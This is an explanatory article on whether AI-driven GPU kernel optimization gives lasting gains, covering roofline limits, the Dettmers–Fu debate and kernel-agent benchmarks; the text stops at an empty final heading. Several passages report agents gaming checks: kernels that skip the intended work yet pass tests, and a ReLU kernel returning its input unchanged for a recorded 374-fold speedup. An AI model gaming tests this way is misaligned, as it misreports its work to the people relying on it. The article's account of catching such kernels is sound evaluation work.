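# Whether automated kernel optimization is a one-off gain or a recurring one

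## What is a kernel, and what limits its speed?

A kernel is a small program that carries out part of an AI model's arithmetic on an accelerator, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU). Each kernel runs one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, adding two arrays or rescaling every row of a table, or several operations merged into one. A language model runs a long series of kernels to produce each word. Automated kernel optimization is the use of software to write and tune these programs. For years specialists wrote the important kernels by hand, and compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, supplied many of the rest. Language models now write and tune kernels too, and people disagree about whether the resulting speedup is a one-off gain or a recurring one.

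Kernels that compute the same result can differ greatly in speed. *AutoKernel* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026) timed the multiplication of two 4096 × 4096 matrices on an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre GPU. NVIDIA's standard library took 183 microseconds, while a starter kernel that ships with the paper's own optimization system took 494. The paper reports that matrix multiplications typically take 60 to 80% of GPU time in large language models, so a factor of 2.7 here matters a lot. To see where the extra 311 microseconds can go, we need to follow the data through the chip.

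### How data moves through a GPU

A GPU consists of many small processors that work in parallel. NVIDIA calls them streaming multiprocessors, or SMs. Its B200, a data-centre chip of the Blackwell generation, has 148 of them. Each SM contains Tensor Cores, which multiply small blocks of matrices, and CUDA cores, which do other arithmetic. For example, CUDA cores add two arrays number by number, according to NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide*.

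The numbers start in main memory, a set of memory stacks beside the processor. They pass through the L2 cache, which serves all the SMs, into a small store inside one SM. Programmers call this store shared memory because the threads running on that SM share it. The results go back to main memory.

Memory farther from the arithmetic units holds more data but delivers it more slowly. The B200 capacities in the table come from NVIDIA's *Tuning CUDA Applications for Blackwell GPU Architecture*. NVIDIA lists 64 TB/s of main-memory bandwidth for a server with eight B200s, or 8 TB/s per chip. The L2 speeds and the two shorter delays come from measurements in Chips and Cheese's *Nvidia's B200*. Chen and Patel (2026) measured the delay from main memory in *Dissecting Nvidia Blackwell*. They also report a shared-memory bandwidth of 128 bytes per clock cycle in each SM, which comes to about 38 TB/s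 across the chip at 2 GHz.

| Where the data sits | Capacity | Delay | Rate, whole chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared memory, inside each SM | 256 KB per SM, about 37 MB in all | about 20 ns | about 38 TB/s |
| L2 cache | 126 MB | about 150 ns, longer to the far half | 17 to 21 TB/s |
| Main memory | 180 GB | about 600 ns | 8 TB/s |

Most kernels work on more data than on-chip memory can hold, so engineers treat main-memory bandwidth as the memory bandwidth that matters, as the cloud provider Modal explains.

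In BF16, a 16-bit number format common in AI, the B200 can perform 2.25 PFLOP/s, or 2.25 quadrillion operations per second, according to Lenovo Press. (The same table also lists 4.5 PFLOP/s, which applies only to matrices with zeros in a prescribed pattern.) At 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth, the Tensor Cores could do 281 operations in the time one byte takes to arrive. A BF16 number occupies two bytes, so the chip has to do more than 560 operations for every number it moves to use all its arithmetic capacity. Adding two arrays takes one operation for every three numbers moved, two fetched and one written back.

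Under these conditions, a program can run faster by doing extra computation that reduces how much data it moves. Chips and Cheese ran a fluid simulation that can store its values in 16 bits while still calculating in 32. Converting between the two formats takes extra arithmetic, but the program typically still runs faster because memory bandwidth was limiting its speed.

### The roofline

Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, turned this balance into a formula that kernel engineers still use. Suppose a kernel performs *N* operations and moves *Q* bytes to or from main memory, on a chip with peak arithmetic rate *P* and memory bandwidth *W*. The arithmetic takes at least *N/P* seconds and the transfers at least *Q/W*. A good kernel fetches the next batch of data while it computes on the present one, so the two times overlap and the longer one governs:

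$$T \geq \max\left(\frac{N}{P}, \frac{Q}{W}\right)$$

Dividing the number of operations by this time gives the highest speed the kernel can reach:

$$\text{attainable speed} = \min(P,\; I \times W), \qquad I = \frac{N}{Q}$$

The ratio *I* is the kernel's arithmetic intensity, its operations per byte (Williams and colleagues call it "operational intensity"). On a graph of speed against intensity, the limit rises in a slanted line and then runs flat, like the outline of a roof. A kernel is memory-bound under the slanted part and compute-bound under the flat part. The two parts meet at *P/W*, which for the B200 is 2,250 divided by 8, or about 281 operations per byte.

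Overlap is an idealization, but assuming it introduces only a limited error. With no overlap, the running time would be the sum of the two times. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, points out that this sum is never more than twice the larger of the two.

Matrix multiplication does well by this measure. Multiplying an *m* by *k* matrix by a *k* by *n* matrix takes about 2*mkn* operations. In BF16 the two inputs and the output together occupy 2(*mk* + *kn* + *mn*) bytes, so the intensity is

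$$I = \frac{mkn}{mk + kn + mn}$$

With all three dimensions at 4096, this reduces to 4096/3, or about 1,365 operations per byte, far above 281. The multiplication requires 137 billion operations and moves 101 MB of data. On a B200, the arithmetic takes 61 microseconds and the transfers take 13, so the multiplication is compute-bound.

Elementwise operations, which treat each number separately, have much lower intensity. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, does one operation for two bytes read and two written, an intensity of 0.25. Its roofline on the B200 is therefore 0.25 × 8 = 2 TFLOP/s, under 0.1% of the 2,250 TFLOP/s the Tensor Cores can reach. ReLU runs on the CUDA cores instead, but 2 TFLOP/s is still under 3% of the 75 TFLOP/s that Lenovo Press lists for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Applied to a 4096 by 4096 matrix, ReLU takes at least 8.4 microseconds. The multiplication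 does 8,192 times as many operations but needs only about seven times as long.

A kernel can therefore be at its roofline while running a thousand times below the chip's peak arithmetic rate. A standalone ReLU on that matrix takes at least 8.4 microseconds, however it is written, if the data must be read from main memory and written back.

A programmer can instead have the multiplication kernel apply ReLU to each result before writing it out. This removes the separate trip through memory and saves 8.4 of about 69 microseconds. Engineers call this fusion. It works by raising intensity, and Williams and colleagues advised programmers to raise a kernel's intensity before trying other optimizations.

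The shape of a tensor (an array of numbers with any number of dimensions) matters as much as the type of operation. NVIDIA's guide describes a linear layer, the basic matrix step in a neural network, with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs. When the layer processes 512 examples at once, its intensity is 315. With a single example, its intensity is 1, because the chip must load the whole weight matrix to use each weight once. At that intensity, a B200 can run the layer at no more than 8 TFLOP/s, about a third of one percent of the chip's peak.

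### Why kernels fall short of their roofline

The figure of 1,365 holds only if the kernel reads each input from main memory exactly once. Each 4096-wide matrix occupies 34 MB, but an SM's shared memory holds 256 KB, so the kernel cuts the output into tiles and computes each tile from strips of the two inputs. Neighbouring tiles need the same strips, so the SMs fetch much of the data many times. How To Scale Your Model gives the intensity for tiles of *a* by *b* as roughly *ab*/(*a* + *b*), which is 64 for tiles of 128 by 128. If all those fetches went to main memory, the multiplication would be memory-bound at 512 TFLOP/s, less than a quarter of peak. The kernel's author can enlarge the tiles until shared memory runs out, or order the work so that neighbouring tiles run together and their strips are already in the L2 cache.

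Tile size also decides how evenly the work divides. Tiles of 128 by 256 cut a 4096-wide output into 512 pieces. If each of the 148 SMs handles one tile at a time, the job takes four rounds, and only 68 SMs have work in the last one. The idle SMs waste about 14% of the chip's capacity over the four rounds. NVIDIA calls this the tail effect. It changes with the width of the matrix and the number of SMs, so a tile size that suits one shape on one chip may be a poor fit for another shape or chip. Very small jobs are limited by latency, rather than by either roofline limit, because there is too little work in flight to cover the delays.

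Williams and colleagues drew such shortfalls as lower ceilings under the roof, and a programmer needs a particular optimization to break through each one. Their example AMD processor had a peak of 17.6 billion operations per second. Code that neither balanced additions with multiplications nor used the processor's parallel instructions could not exceed 2.2 billion, an eightfold loss due entirely to how the program was written.

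The practical speed limit is a little lower than the datasheet suggests. Chen and Patel found that one common type of copy from the B200's main memory levels off at about 6.6 TB/s. They also found that large matrix instructions come close to the Tensor Cores' peak when hundreds are in flight, but kernels typically keep only one to four in flight, and four reach at most 78 to 80% of the peak. How To Scale Your Model similarly reports that H100s and B200s can usually reach 80 to 85% of the advertised rate. A kernel at 80% of its datasheet limit may therefore have very little left to gain.

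### Measuring what is left

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that a kernel or a whole workload achieves. In Jaber and Jaber's H100 test, the library kernel reached 76% and the starter kernel 28%. Utilization is a fair measure of quality for compute-bound work but nearly useless for memory-bound work, where even a perfect ReLU kernel reaches less than 0.1%.

The better measure is headroom, the gap between a kernel's running time and its speed-of-light bound, which is the shortest time a given chip could take to run the operation, computed from its hardware limits. For the H100 multiplication the bound is 139 microseconds, so the library kernel could become at most 1.3 times faster and the starter kernel at most 3.6 times faster. Jaber and Jaber also timed a kernel for RMSNorm, which rescales each row of a matrix to a standard size. On an 8192-wide matrix it took 96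 microseconds and used 83% of the H100's memory bandwidth. The bound there is 80 microseconds, so a rewrite could make the kernel at most 1.2 times faster.

Ordinary profiling tools do not show how much faster a kernel could run. Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026) explain in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* that a profile describes only the implementation being measured. A kernel that needlessly reads its input three times may keep the memory system fully busy and look excellent in a profile, even though most of its running time is avoidable.

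A speedup depends on its baseline, the existing implementation it is measured against. The RMSNorm kernel runs in 96 microseconds. That is 5.29 times as fast as PyTorch, the standard framework for AI programs, in its default mode, and 2.83 times as fast as PyTorch with its compiler switched on. A large speedup often reflects a weak baseline more than the quality of the new kernel. Neither of these ratios shows how far the kernel is from the bound.

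### The kernel agent

A kernel agent is a language model in a loop that writes a kernel, compiles it, checks its output, times it and revises it. In AutoKernel, the model edits a single file, and a test program compares the results with a trusted reference over many shapes and number formats, including inputs that expose rounding errors. If the new version passes and runs more than 1% faster, the system keeps it; otherwise it restores the previous one. A round takes about 90 seconds, which allows 300 to 400 attempts in ten hours. The system moves to another kernel after five failures in a row or two hours, or once the kernel has doubled in speed or reached 90% of the chip's peak. In one run that Hari and colleagues timed, model calls took 21% of the time and compiling, running and profiling took 79%. Agents sometimes produce kernels that skip the intended computation and still pass the tests.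 Hari and colleagues use the speed-of-light bound to help catch them, since a kernel that beats the bound cannot have done all the work. They found that without such filtering, reported speedups would be inflated by up to 1.9 times.

*Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs*, a survey by Yu, Zang and colleagues (2026), describes kernels as so closely tied to particular hardware and workloads that they are hard to reuse across GPU generations. One reason is that, under the roofline model, the same operation can be memory-bound on one GPU and compute-bound on the next. NVIDIA's linear layer has an intensity of 195 FLOPs per byte when run on 256 examples, which makes it memory-bound on a B200. NVIDIA's preliminary figures for the generation after Blackwell are 4 PFLOP/s and 22 TB/s, which put the threshold near 182, so the same layer would be compute-bound there.

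Each combination of chip, number format, algorithm and tensor shape thus has a maximum speed that tuning cannot raise. The dispute is over how quickly new combinations appear, and whether the gains from one add to the gains from the next.

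## Who says the gains run out, and who says they recur?

### One-off features

Tim Dettmers, an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University and a research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI, argues that the gains are running out. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, a December 2025 blog post on artificial general intelligence, he says that GPUs stopped improving in performance per cost around 2018, and that chipmakers have since added "one-off features that exhaust quickly". He later wrote that an AI model had produced more than 95% of the post's text, mostly from his dictation, so its exact wording matters less than its argument.

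The argument starts from the difficulty of moving data. Smaller transistors let a chip do more arithmetic, but data still has to travel across the chip, and larger memories are farther from the arithmetic units. Dettmers says that a designer could easily fit 10 exaflops (10,000 PFLOP/s) on a chip but would have no way to supply it with enough data. The roofline formula shows the same limit. If NVIDIA doubled the B200's arithmetic rate and left its memory alone, the threshold for compute-bound work would rise from 281 operations per byte to about 562, and kernels with an intensity below 281 would run no faster.

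Dettmers lists the added features in order: 16-bit arithmetic, Tensor Cores, high-bandwidth memory, a unit that copies blocks of data in the background (NVIDIA's TMA), 8-bit arithmetic and 4-bit arithmetic. He believes the list is finished, partly because of his own research into which low-precision formats work best. He expects any further format to save memory but run slower, or to run faster but use more memory. He still hopes for better memory and packaging, and for improvements in how racks of GPUs work together, though he thinks the rack-level gains will run out in 2026 or 2027.

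Dettmers's list rests on a general principle that steady progress in any field needs exponentially growing resources, because new ideas mostly refine old ones. He says switching to an unrelated problem can get around this, and gives the GPU features as his example, but adds that each new problem soon meets diminishing returns too. This is close to what other people call a recurring gain. The six GPU features were each one-off gains, but together they look a lot like a trend, and the disagreement is over whether a seventh will follow.

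Most of this concerns chips and bears on kernels only indirectly. Dettmers measures performance per cost, and *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) gives him some support, finding that gains in GPU performance have generally come with greater energy use and higher prices. But kernel work could keep recurring even if GPUs have stalled by Dettmers's measure. If a new chip has a different balance of memory and arithmetic, or a new copying unit, kernels tuned for the previous chip will leave some of its speed unused, whatever the chip's price.

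He says little about software, but he calls efficient large-scale serving of models "largely a solved engineering problem" and says that even a superintelligence could not improve it by much. He seems to have meant this, since he recalls in a January 2026 post that he left efficiency research in August 2024 partly because he thought its returns were diminishing.

In an earlier essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, written when GPT-4 was OpenAI's latest release, Brian concluded that the optimization of kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming its GPUs, "has exhausted its low-hanging fruit". One commenter replied that it was unclear what the argument for this was.

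Brian makes a thin argument that the gains run out. Brian compares machine-generated code to a power plant that sends its electricity through a giant flashlight onto solar panels. Writing a kernel by hand removes the flashlight, which an engineer can do only once. In Brian's view, a better engineer may then write a slightly faster kernel, but the difference is tiny compared with the gap between any hand-written kernel and the generated code. Brian offers no measurements of how close kernels had come to their limits.

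Jaber and Jaber's 2026 tests on the H100 agree with the essay in one case and contradict it in another. NVIDIA's library kernel for matrix multiplication had little left to gain, but a good RMSNorm kernel ran 2.83 times as fast as the code from PyTorch's compiler, so large gains were still available years after the chip's release.

Brian also admits that kernels are specific to particular operations, so a model that needs new operations will run on poorly tuned code until engineers catch up. This weakens the conclusion, because each new operation brings new room for optimization. Brian mainly sees this as slowing research, since it pushes researchers towards operations that already have fast kernels. The commenter argues instead that if AI programming assistants learned to optimize kernels, new algorithms could compete with established ones on equal terms.

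### Idle hardware

Dan Fu, an assistant professor at the University of California, San Diego, answered Dettmers within days in *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. Fu is also Vice President of Kernels at Together AI, a company that serves AI models and tunes kernels for its customers. *Research POV* (2025), Together AI's summary of the essay, gives his central numbers. Leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often use only about 20% of their chips' peak arithmetic rate. Inference, which means running a finished model, often uses a single-digit percentage.

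The training figure suggests a lot of room for improvement. A run at 20% of peak could become at most five times faster on the same chips, or about four times faster if hardware in practice reaches at most 80 to 85% of its advertised rate. Better kernels could supply only part of that speedup, because some of the idle time comes from chips waiting for one another. The speedup is also finite, so a lab that achieved all of it could gain nothing more by raising utilization.

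The inference figure is much weaker evidence, because low utilization is often what a perfect kernel would achieve. Take the linear layer from NVIDIA's guide, with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs, and let it process 14 examples at once. Its intensity is then

$$I = \frac{14 \times 1024 \times 4096}{14 \times 1024 + 1024 \times 4096 + 14 \times 4096} \approx 13.8$$

Dividing by the B200's threshold of 281 gives 4.9%, the highest share of the chip's BF16 peak that any kernel can reach on this layer. An operator could raise that limit by processing more examples together, but that is a decision about how to serve users, who may have to wait longer for their answers.

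Together AI says that designing software and hardware together will unlock "the next order of magnitude". Going from 20% to 100% of peak yields only a factor of five, so the rest has to come from raising the peak itself. The company mentions one way to do that, training in 4-bit numbers. Dettmers and Fu can both be right that 4-bit arithmetic is the last in a series of gains that has run out, as Dettmers says, and that training has yet to benefit from it, as Fu says.

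Fu also argues that models are a "lagging indicator". When he wrote, the latest models had been trained on older hardware, and clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs had barely entered use. If so, some progress is already on its way whatever happens to chip design. This argument has little bearing on kernels, and it doesn't cover what happens once the new clusters are running.

Fu has a commercial interest in the answer. Together AI advertises that its kernel team cut a voice-agent company's response time on B200s 3.6-fold, from 281 to 77 milliseconds, by running a whole model as a single kernel. The team also helped the customer choose the model's architecture, so the kernel may not account for all of the improvement. Outsiders can check the 20% figure, which concerns well-known training runs. The choice of measure is a greater risk, because measuring utilization makes the unused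 capacity look larger than measuring headroom would.

Dettmers and Fu discussed hardware and AI agents on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (January 2026), hosted by the investor Matt Turck. According to the show notes, they agreed that usefulness and diffusion matter because AI's impact comes from people putting it to use. Both also favored using agents. Fu said that agents had crossed a threshold even for writing GPU kernels, the "final boss" of programming, and compared using them to managing interns who need clear context and supervision. Dettmers urged listeners to use agents or be left behind. On hardware, according to the notes, Dettmers argued from the limits of memory movement and Fu from unused capacity, as they did in their essays.

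Together AI describes Fu as acknowledging real physical constraints, and Dettmers admits in his essay that much efficiency is missing outside the largest companies. Serving a big model cheaply takes many GPUs and many users, he explains, because the operator has to overlap computation with network traffic. The main open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, do not match that efficiency on a small scale. With better software, he writes, people could run a model of about 300 billion parameters as efficiently as OpenAI or Anthropic run theirs. His claim that serving is solved therefore applies to large-scale serving, and by his own account smaller operators still have much to gain.

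### A moving target

Neither essay's argument depends on the limit changing often, but frequent changes matter more in the research on kernel agents. If kernels are as hard to reuse across GPU generations as Yu and colleagues say, engineers have to redo their work for each new chip.

Dylan Patel, the founder of the chip-analysis firm SemiAnalysis, sees the same thing happen with models. In The MAD Podcast's *Dylan Patel* (2026), he describes InferenceMAX, his firm's public benchmark, which runs vLLM and SGLang every night on nine kinds of GPU. He says the results shift daily or almost daily because the software keeps changing. He calls peak performance on a new model "a moving target" and says NVIDIA's advantage is how quickly its chips reach it.

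That makes the optimization lag important. This is the time between when a chip, format or architecture arrives and when it has well-tuned kernels. Patel reasons that if the best model changes only every three months, a rival chipmaker has three months to get one design running well, and NVIDIA's software lead matters less. Kernel agents that shortened the lag would have a similar effect.

Patel's benchmark also reflects improvements outside kernels. Coding agents, for example, keep switching between parts of a large codebase, and their operators pay mostly for processing input. Storing the intermediate results and fetching them when the agent returns can cut that cost dramatically. Patel points out that this is memory and storage management, not CUDA. A rising score can therefore overstate how much kernel writers have contributed.

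Patel makes his largest claim in *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, a podcast interview by the investment firm Sequoia Capital. He says that designing the model, the kernels and the chip together turns separate twofold gains into a hundredfold one. A hundredfold gain takes almost seven independent doublings, and kernels would account for only some of them. His example still shows how new kernel work arises. The Chinese company DeepSeek shaped its model's experts (subnetworks, only a few of which process each word) to suit NVIDIA's Hopper chips, and Google's TPUs struggle to run that model.

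Patel also depends on companies with a stake in the matter. NVIDIA, AMD, OpenAI, Together AI and others donate the GPUs for his benchmark, and he values those GPUs at about $60 million. Chip and cloud companies gain if buyers believe software will keep making their hardware faster. Readers can check the daily changes in his public nightly results, but the hundredfold figure is only an argument.

### Four separate claims

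People on both sides tend to treat four separate claims as one: that speed has a limit, that current software is near it, that the limit changes, and that these changes make progress permanently faster. The table shows each writer's position.

| | A ceiling exists | We are near it | It moves | Its movement brings lasting acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dettmers | Yes | Yes, at the frontier laboratories | It did, but the features that moved it are used up | No |
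| Brian | Yes | Yes, for established operations | Yes, when models need new functions | No, AI progress is slowing |
| Fu, as summarized by Together AI | Yes | No | Yes, with 4-bit training and newer clusters | Makes no such claim |
| Patel, on The MAD Podcast | Does not discuss it | Not for long, since each new model restarts the work | Yes | Makes no such claim |

Hardly anyone disputes that a ceiling exists. Even Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, which discusses an "intelligence explosion" driven by AI improving AI as a serious possibility, predicts that software, chip technology and chip production will all eventually plateau. Dettmers and Fu disagree mainly about how near the ceiling is. Evidence that it is far away would refute Dettmers, but it wouldn't show that gains recur, because even a large gap can close once and stay closed.

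Kernel optimization can deliver a gain on every new chip without making speed grow any faster from one chip to the next. Suppose a new chip arrives every two years with twice the speed limit of the last, and untuned code runs at half the limit. If untuned code runs at speed 1 on the first chip, it runs at 2 and 4 on the next two. A kernel agent that tunes all the code on the day each chip arrives raises those speeds to 2, 4 and 8. The agent doubles speed on every chip, but speed still doubles every two years with or without it.

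Faster kernels would change the doubling time only if they brought the next chip or the next architecture forward. The commenter on Brian's essay suggests that cheap, fast kernels might do this by making experiments cheaper, so that researchers could find better algorithms sooner. Dettmers rejects the equivalent argument for hardware. He thinks that even a superintelligence would not speed up the development, manufacture and testing of new memory, and that AI that improves AI would fill gaps in capability without setting off a runaway effect.

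## How close to the limit do automated kernels get on one chip?

If the chip, number formats and models stay the same, kernel agents can keep finding faster code until they reach the speed-of-light bound or run out of optimizations to try. To estimate how soon that will happen, we need to know how far each kernel is from its bound, which a speedup alone does not show.

### Measuring the distance

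*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) contains 235 kernel problems for NVIDIA's B200, drawn from 124 AI models. An agent receives a PyTorch program and must write a faster kernel that gives the same results, usually on 16 sets of tensor shapes. The problems form four collections: 94 single operations, 82 fused operations, 33 quantized operations (which use 8-bit or 4-bit numbers), and 26 operations from FlashInfer-Bench, an earlier benchmark of inference kernels.

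NVIDIA's tool SOLAR computes the bound from the PyTorch program. It traces the program to list the operations and tensor shapes, then rewrites each operation in a standard index notation that makes the arithmetic and the bytes easy to count. If SOLAR has no rule for rewriting an operation, a language model writes one, and the tool tests it against PyTorch's output. SOLAR then applies the roofline formula, assuming perfect fusion, so intermediate results never travel to main memory. For example, one problem multiplies two matrices and adds a third array to the result. SOLAR counts about 126 MB of traffic and 427 operations per byte, so the problem is limited by compute, and its bound is 0.06 milliseconds.

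The benchmark then scores each kernel. If the baseline takes time $T_b$, the new kernel takes $T_k$ and the bound is $T_{SOL}$, the score is

$$S = \frac{T_b - T_{SOL}}{(T_k - T_{SOL}) + (T_b - T_{SOL})}$$

A kernel that only matches the baseline scores 0.5, and a kernel at the bound scores 1. Rearranging the formula gives a more intuitive reading:

$$\frac{1}{S} - 1 = \frac{T_k - T_{SOL}}{T_b - T_{SOL}}$$

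The right-hand side is the share of the baseline's avoidable time that remains with the new kernel. A score of 0.8 means that a quarter of that time remains.

Lin and colleagues ran their own agents on the problems and compared each kernel's speedup over PyTorch with its distance from the bound, $T_k/T_{SOL}$. The correlation, on logarithmic scales, was only 0.10. A kernel could run ten times as fast as PyTorch and still take more than ten times as long as the bound. The reason is that the two quantities multiply to a number that depends only on the problem:

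$$\frac{T_{ref}}{T_k} \times \frac{T_k}{T_{SOL}} = \frac{T_{ref}}{T_{SOL}}$$

Here $T_{ref}$ is the PyTorch program's time. On any one problem, doubling the speed halves the distance. But some PyTorch programs waste far more time than others, so a large speedup may only mean that there was a lot of waste to remove. Speedup predicts the share of avoidable time that a kernel removes better than it predicts the distance, with a correlation of 0.81, but the score predicts that share better still, with a correlation of 0.98.

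Although NVIDIA's agents could use only PyTorch and standard Python packages, their solutions had a median score of 0.732 against the original programs, which corresponds to removing about 63% of the avoidable time. NVIDIA then made such solutions the baseline for later entrants, so a score of 0.5 on the public leaderboard means matching code that is already optimized.

### Amazon's search

*CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the most thorough search so far, an Amazon system that ran more than a thousand sessions of Claude Opus 5.5 at once. On November 11, 2026, the system's kernels ranked first on the three SOL-ExecBench boards that Amazon had entered publicly.

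Each problem has one controller, a model session that reads an archive of every correct kernel found so far. The controller picks one to improve, or asks for a new design, and writes a direction to try. Other sessions work as kernel agents, each following one direction on a B200 until it has a correct kernel. The new kernel then joins the archive and the controller chooses again. Programs outside the model check correctness, and they test each new best kernel on additional shapes and extreme values. The agents started without reference kernels and never saw official scores, although they could read NVIDIA's library headers and the web.

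The archive keeps slow kernels because a slow design can turn out to be a good starting point. On one quantized problem, the search had reached 9.7 times the baseline's speed when the controller switched it to a different attention design. The first attempt reached only 1.5 times. The next child fixed a problem with register use and reached 7.1, and a third combined the new design with the best kernel found elsewhere and reached 14.0. The search eventually reached 27.4. The best kernel that did not descend from the slow attempt reached 24.9, so keeping the slow kernel may have added about 10%, though the other lines received only 7% of the attempts.

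When timed on NVIDIA's site, the kernels for 209 problems were on average 4.40 times as fast as the baseline (geometric mean; the median was 3.78). Thirty-nine were at least ten times as fast, and only two were slower. The site also accepted Amazon's kernels for the 26 FlashInfer problems as correct, but Amazon did not publish their speeds.

| Collection | Speedup reached | Speedup at the bound | Factor left | Mean score |
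|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 4.04 | about 10 | about 2.5 | 0.823 |
| Fused operations | 3.62 | about 10 | about 2.8 | 0.819 |
| Quantized operations | 9.19 | about 38 | about 4.1 | 0.910 |

### How much room remains

By these averages, a perfect kernel for a single operation would run about two and a half times as fast as Amazon's, and a perfect quantized kernel about four times as fast. The comparison is rough because the two columns may use different kinds of average. The speedups reached are geometric means. If the speedups at the bound are arithmetic means, a few problems with very large possible speedups could inflate them. For example, if the bounds on two problems allow speedups of 2 and 18, the arithmetic mean is 10 and the geometric mean is 6, so perfect kernels for both would seem to reach only 6 out of a possible 10.

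As a partial check, the scores suggest that Amazon's kernels removed a little under 80% of the avoidable time on single and fused operations, and about 90% on quantized ones. By this measure the quantized kernels are the closest to the bound, yet they also have the largest speedup factor left. If the bound is 1 unit of time, the quantized baseline takes 38 and Amazon's kernel about 4. The search has removed about 34 of the 37 avoidable units, but the kernel could still become about four times faster. The remaining factor is the more useful number for judging how much speedup is still to come.

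Results from Hari and colleagues allow a cleaner comparison on an older chip, the H100. For each of 59 problems from KernelBench, a widely used set of 250 kernel tasks, they took the best valid kernel from all their runs. Those kernels averaged 3.91 times PyTorch's speed, while kernels at the bound would average 7.46 times. Both figures are geometric means over the same problems, so dividing them shows that the best kernels took on average 1.9 times as long as the bound. The models were GPT-5.2 and its predecessors, well behind the ones Amazon used.

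PyTorch's *KernelAgent* reports a much higher figure, 89% of the roofline on KernelBench's 100 single-operation tasks, also on an H100, but it measures something different. PyTorch's team took the higher of two readings from NVIDIA's profiler, the share of peak arithmetic throughput and the share of peak memory throughput. These readings show how busy the hardware was, and some of that work may have been unnecessary. The kernels averaged 1.56 times the speed of code from PyTorch's compiler and beat it on 65 of the 100 tasks.

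### Most of the gain comes early

Amazon's search made most of its progress early. From about 1% of the way through the run to the end, the mean score on Amazon's own machines rose from 0.747 to 0.893 for single operations, from 0.682 to 0.899 for fused operations, and from 0.835 to 0.938 for quantized ones. These scores exceed the official ones because Amazon's chips ran at a higher clock speed than NVIDIA's test site. Each board made 73 to 85% of its rise in the first 15% of the run. Progress was even more concentrated when measured by the number of candidate kernels tried. The first 2% of candidates brought 81% of the gain over each problem's first correct kernel, and the first 15% brought 93%.

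Part of this apparent saturation comes from the score, which flattens as kernels approach the bound. If the bound allows a 38-fold speedup, a kernel 14 times as fast as the baseline scores 0.956 and one 27 times as fast scores 0.989, so nearly doubling the speed adds only 0.03. For this reason, Qu and colleagues had their agents maximize speedup for most of the run. In one of their case studies, a kernel for a vision model went from 5.7 times the baseline's speed about 8% of the way through the run to 15.2 times near the end. In another, a kernel for a single operation went from 2.1 times after 2% of the run to 5.6 times. They picked these cases to show how a slower kernel can lead to the best one, so the cases may not be typical.

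Returns also diminished for speed. In an earlier experiment, Amazon compared its controller with a fixed rule for choosing which kernel to improve. When each ran for 24 hours, the controller made 2.4 times as many correct attempts and found faster kernels on 35 of 38 problems, but its average speed advantage was only 14%. With equal numbers of attempts, the controller did better on 15 problems and worse on 23, so its lead came from making more attempts.

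If late attempts bring so little improvement, an agent could save money by stopping early. Hari and colleagues tested two stopping rules that apply only after a kernel has beaten PyTorch. One ends the search when the kernel's time comes within a chosen percentage of the bound, and the other ends it after a chosen number of attempts without improvement. They replayed logs of runs that had used 40 attempts per problem to calculate what each rule would have saved. The best settings would have cut token use by 19 to 43% and kept at least 95% of the average speedup.

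With GPT-5.2, stopping within 25% of the bound saved 15% of the tokens and kept 99.6% of the speedup, so some kernels got close to the bound well before their 40 attempts ran out. Other successful settings were much looser, and the best one for GPT-5 treated 3.5 times the bound as close enough. Hari and colleagues chose the settings using the same logs on which they measured the savings, so the savings would probably be smaller on new problems.

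The second rule can also end a search that has stalled but could still improve. When Hari and colleagues stopped after four attempts without progress, the two rules together saved 61% of the tokens but lost 15% of the speedup. An example from PyTorch's team shows what such a rule could miss. Its agent cut the time to multiply a large matrix by a vector from 9.52 milliseconds to 6.80 and then to 6.20, where progress seemed to be ending. Reorganizing the memory reads then brought the time down to 4.03, and giving each row of the matrix its own program brought it to 1.95. A search that stopped at 6.20 would have missed this threefold gain. A model working without hardware measurements did get stuck, at 3.20.

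### The choice of baseline

The same kernels can look much better or worse depending on the baseline. On Amazon's machines, its kernels for all 235 problems were 11.2 times as fast as code from PyTorch's compiler. At the test site's clock speed, they were 4.47 times as fast as NVIDIA's baseline. Qu and colleagues attribute a factor of about 1.19 in the difference to Amazon's faster clock and a factor of about 2.11 to the slower compiled code.

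A fairer baseline can turn an apparent gain into a loss. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to write kernels for the KernelBench tasks on an H200. Each model answered five times without feedback, and its fastest correct answer counted. Under the usual rules, GPT-5.5's kernels averaged 1.43 times PyTorch's speed. After Zhang and colleagues made two changes, the average fell to 0.88 times.

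The first change added one line of code to the baseline so that PyTorch multiplies 32-bit matrices on the Tensor Cores, which are much faster than the default CUDA cores but slightly less precise here. On fused operations, this alone cut GPT-5.5's average from 1.67 to 0.88. The second change added hidden tests with negative, very small and larger inputs. The standard tests used only positive numbers, so one kernel for ReLU could return its input unchanged and still pass, with a recorded speedup of 374-fold.

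Like the 1.43, the 0.88 does not hold in every setting. In BF16, where PyTorch already uses the Tensor Cores, GPT-5.5's fused kernels averaged 1.63 times PyTorch's speed. The models also never saw how fast their code ran, so the test provides little evidence of how fast kernels would be after a long search.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBenchX*, found similarly weak results across 176 tasks and five systems. The median speedup among correct kernels was 1.0008x, and 46.6% of them were slower than ordinary PyTorch. That share was 18% on an A100 and 76% on an L20. Over three rounds of edits, one system raised its share of correct kernels from 18% to 31%, but its average speedup fell from 1.58x to 1.44x. Most of the edits repaired errors, and the repaired kernels tended to be slow.

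These systems used weaker models and much shorter searches than Amazon's. None of the five produced a correct kernel in 30 attempts at quantized tasks, but by November 2026 Amazon had correct kernels for all 33 quantized problems in SOL-ExecBench.

### A stalled search or an unreachable bound?

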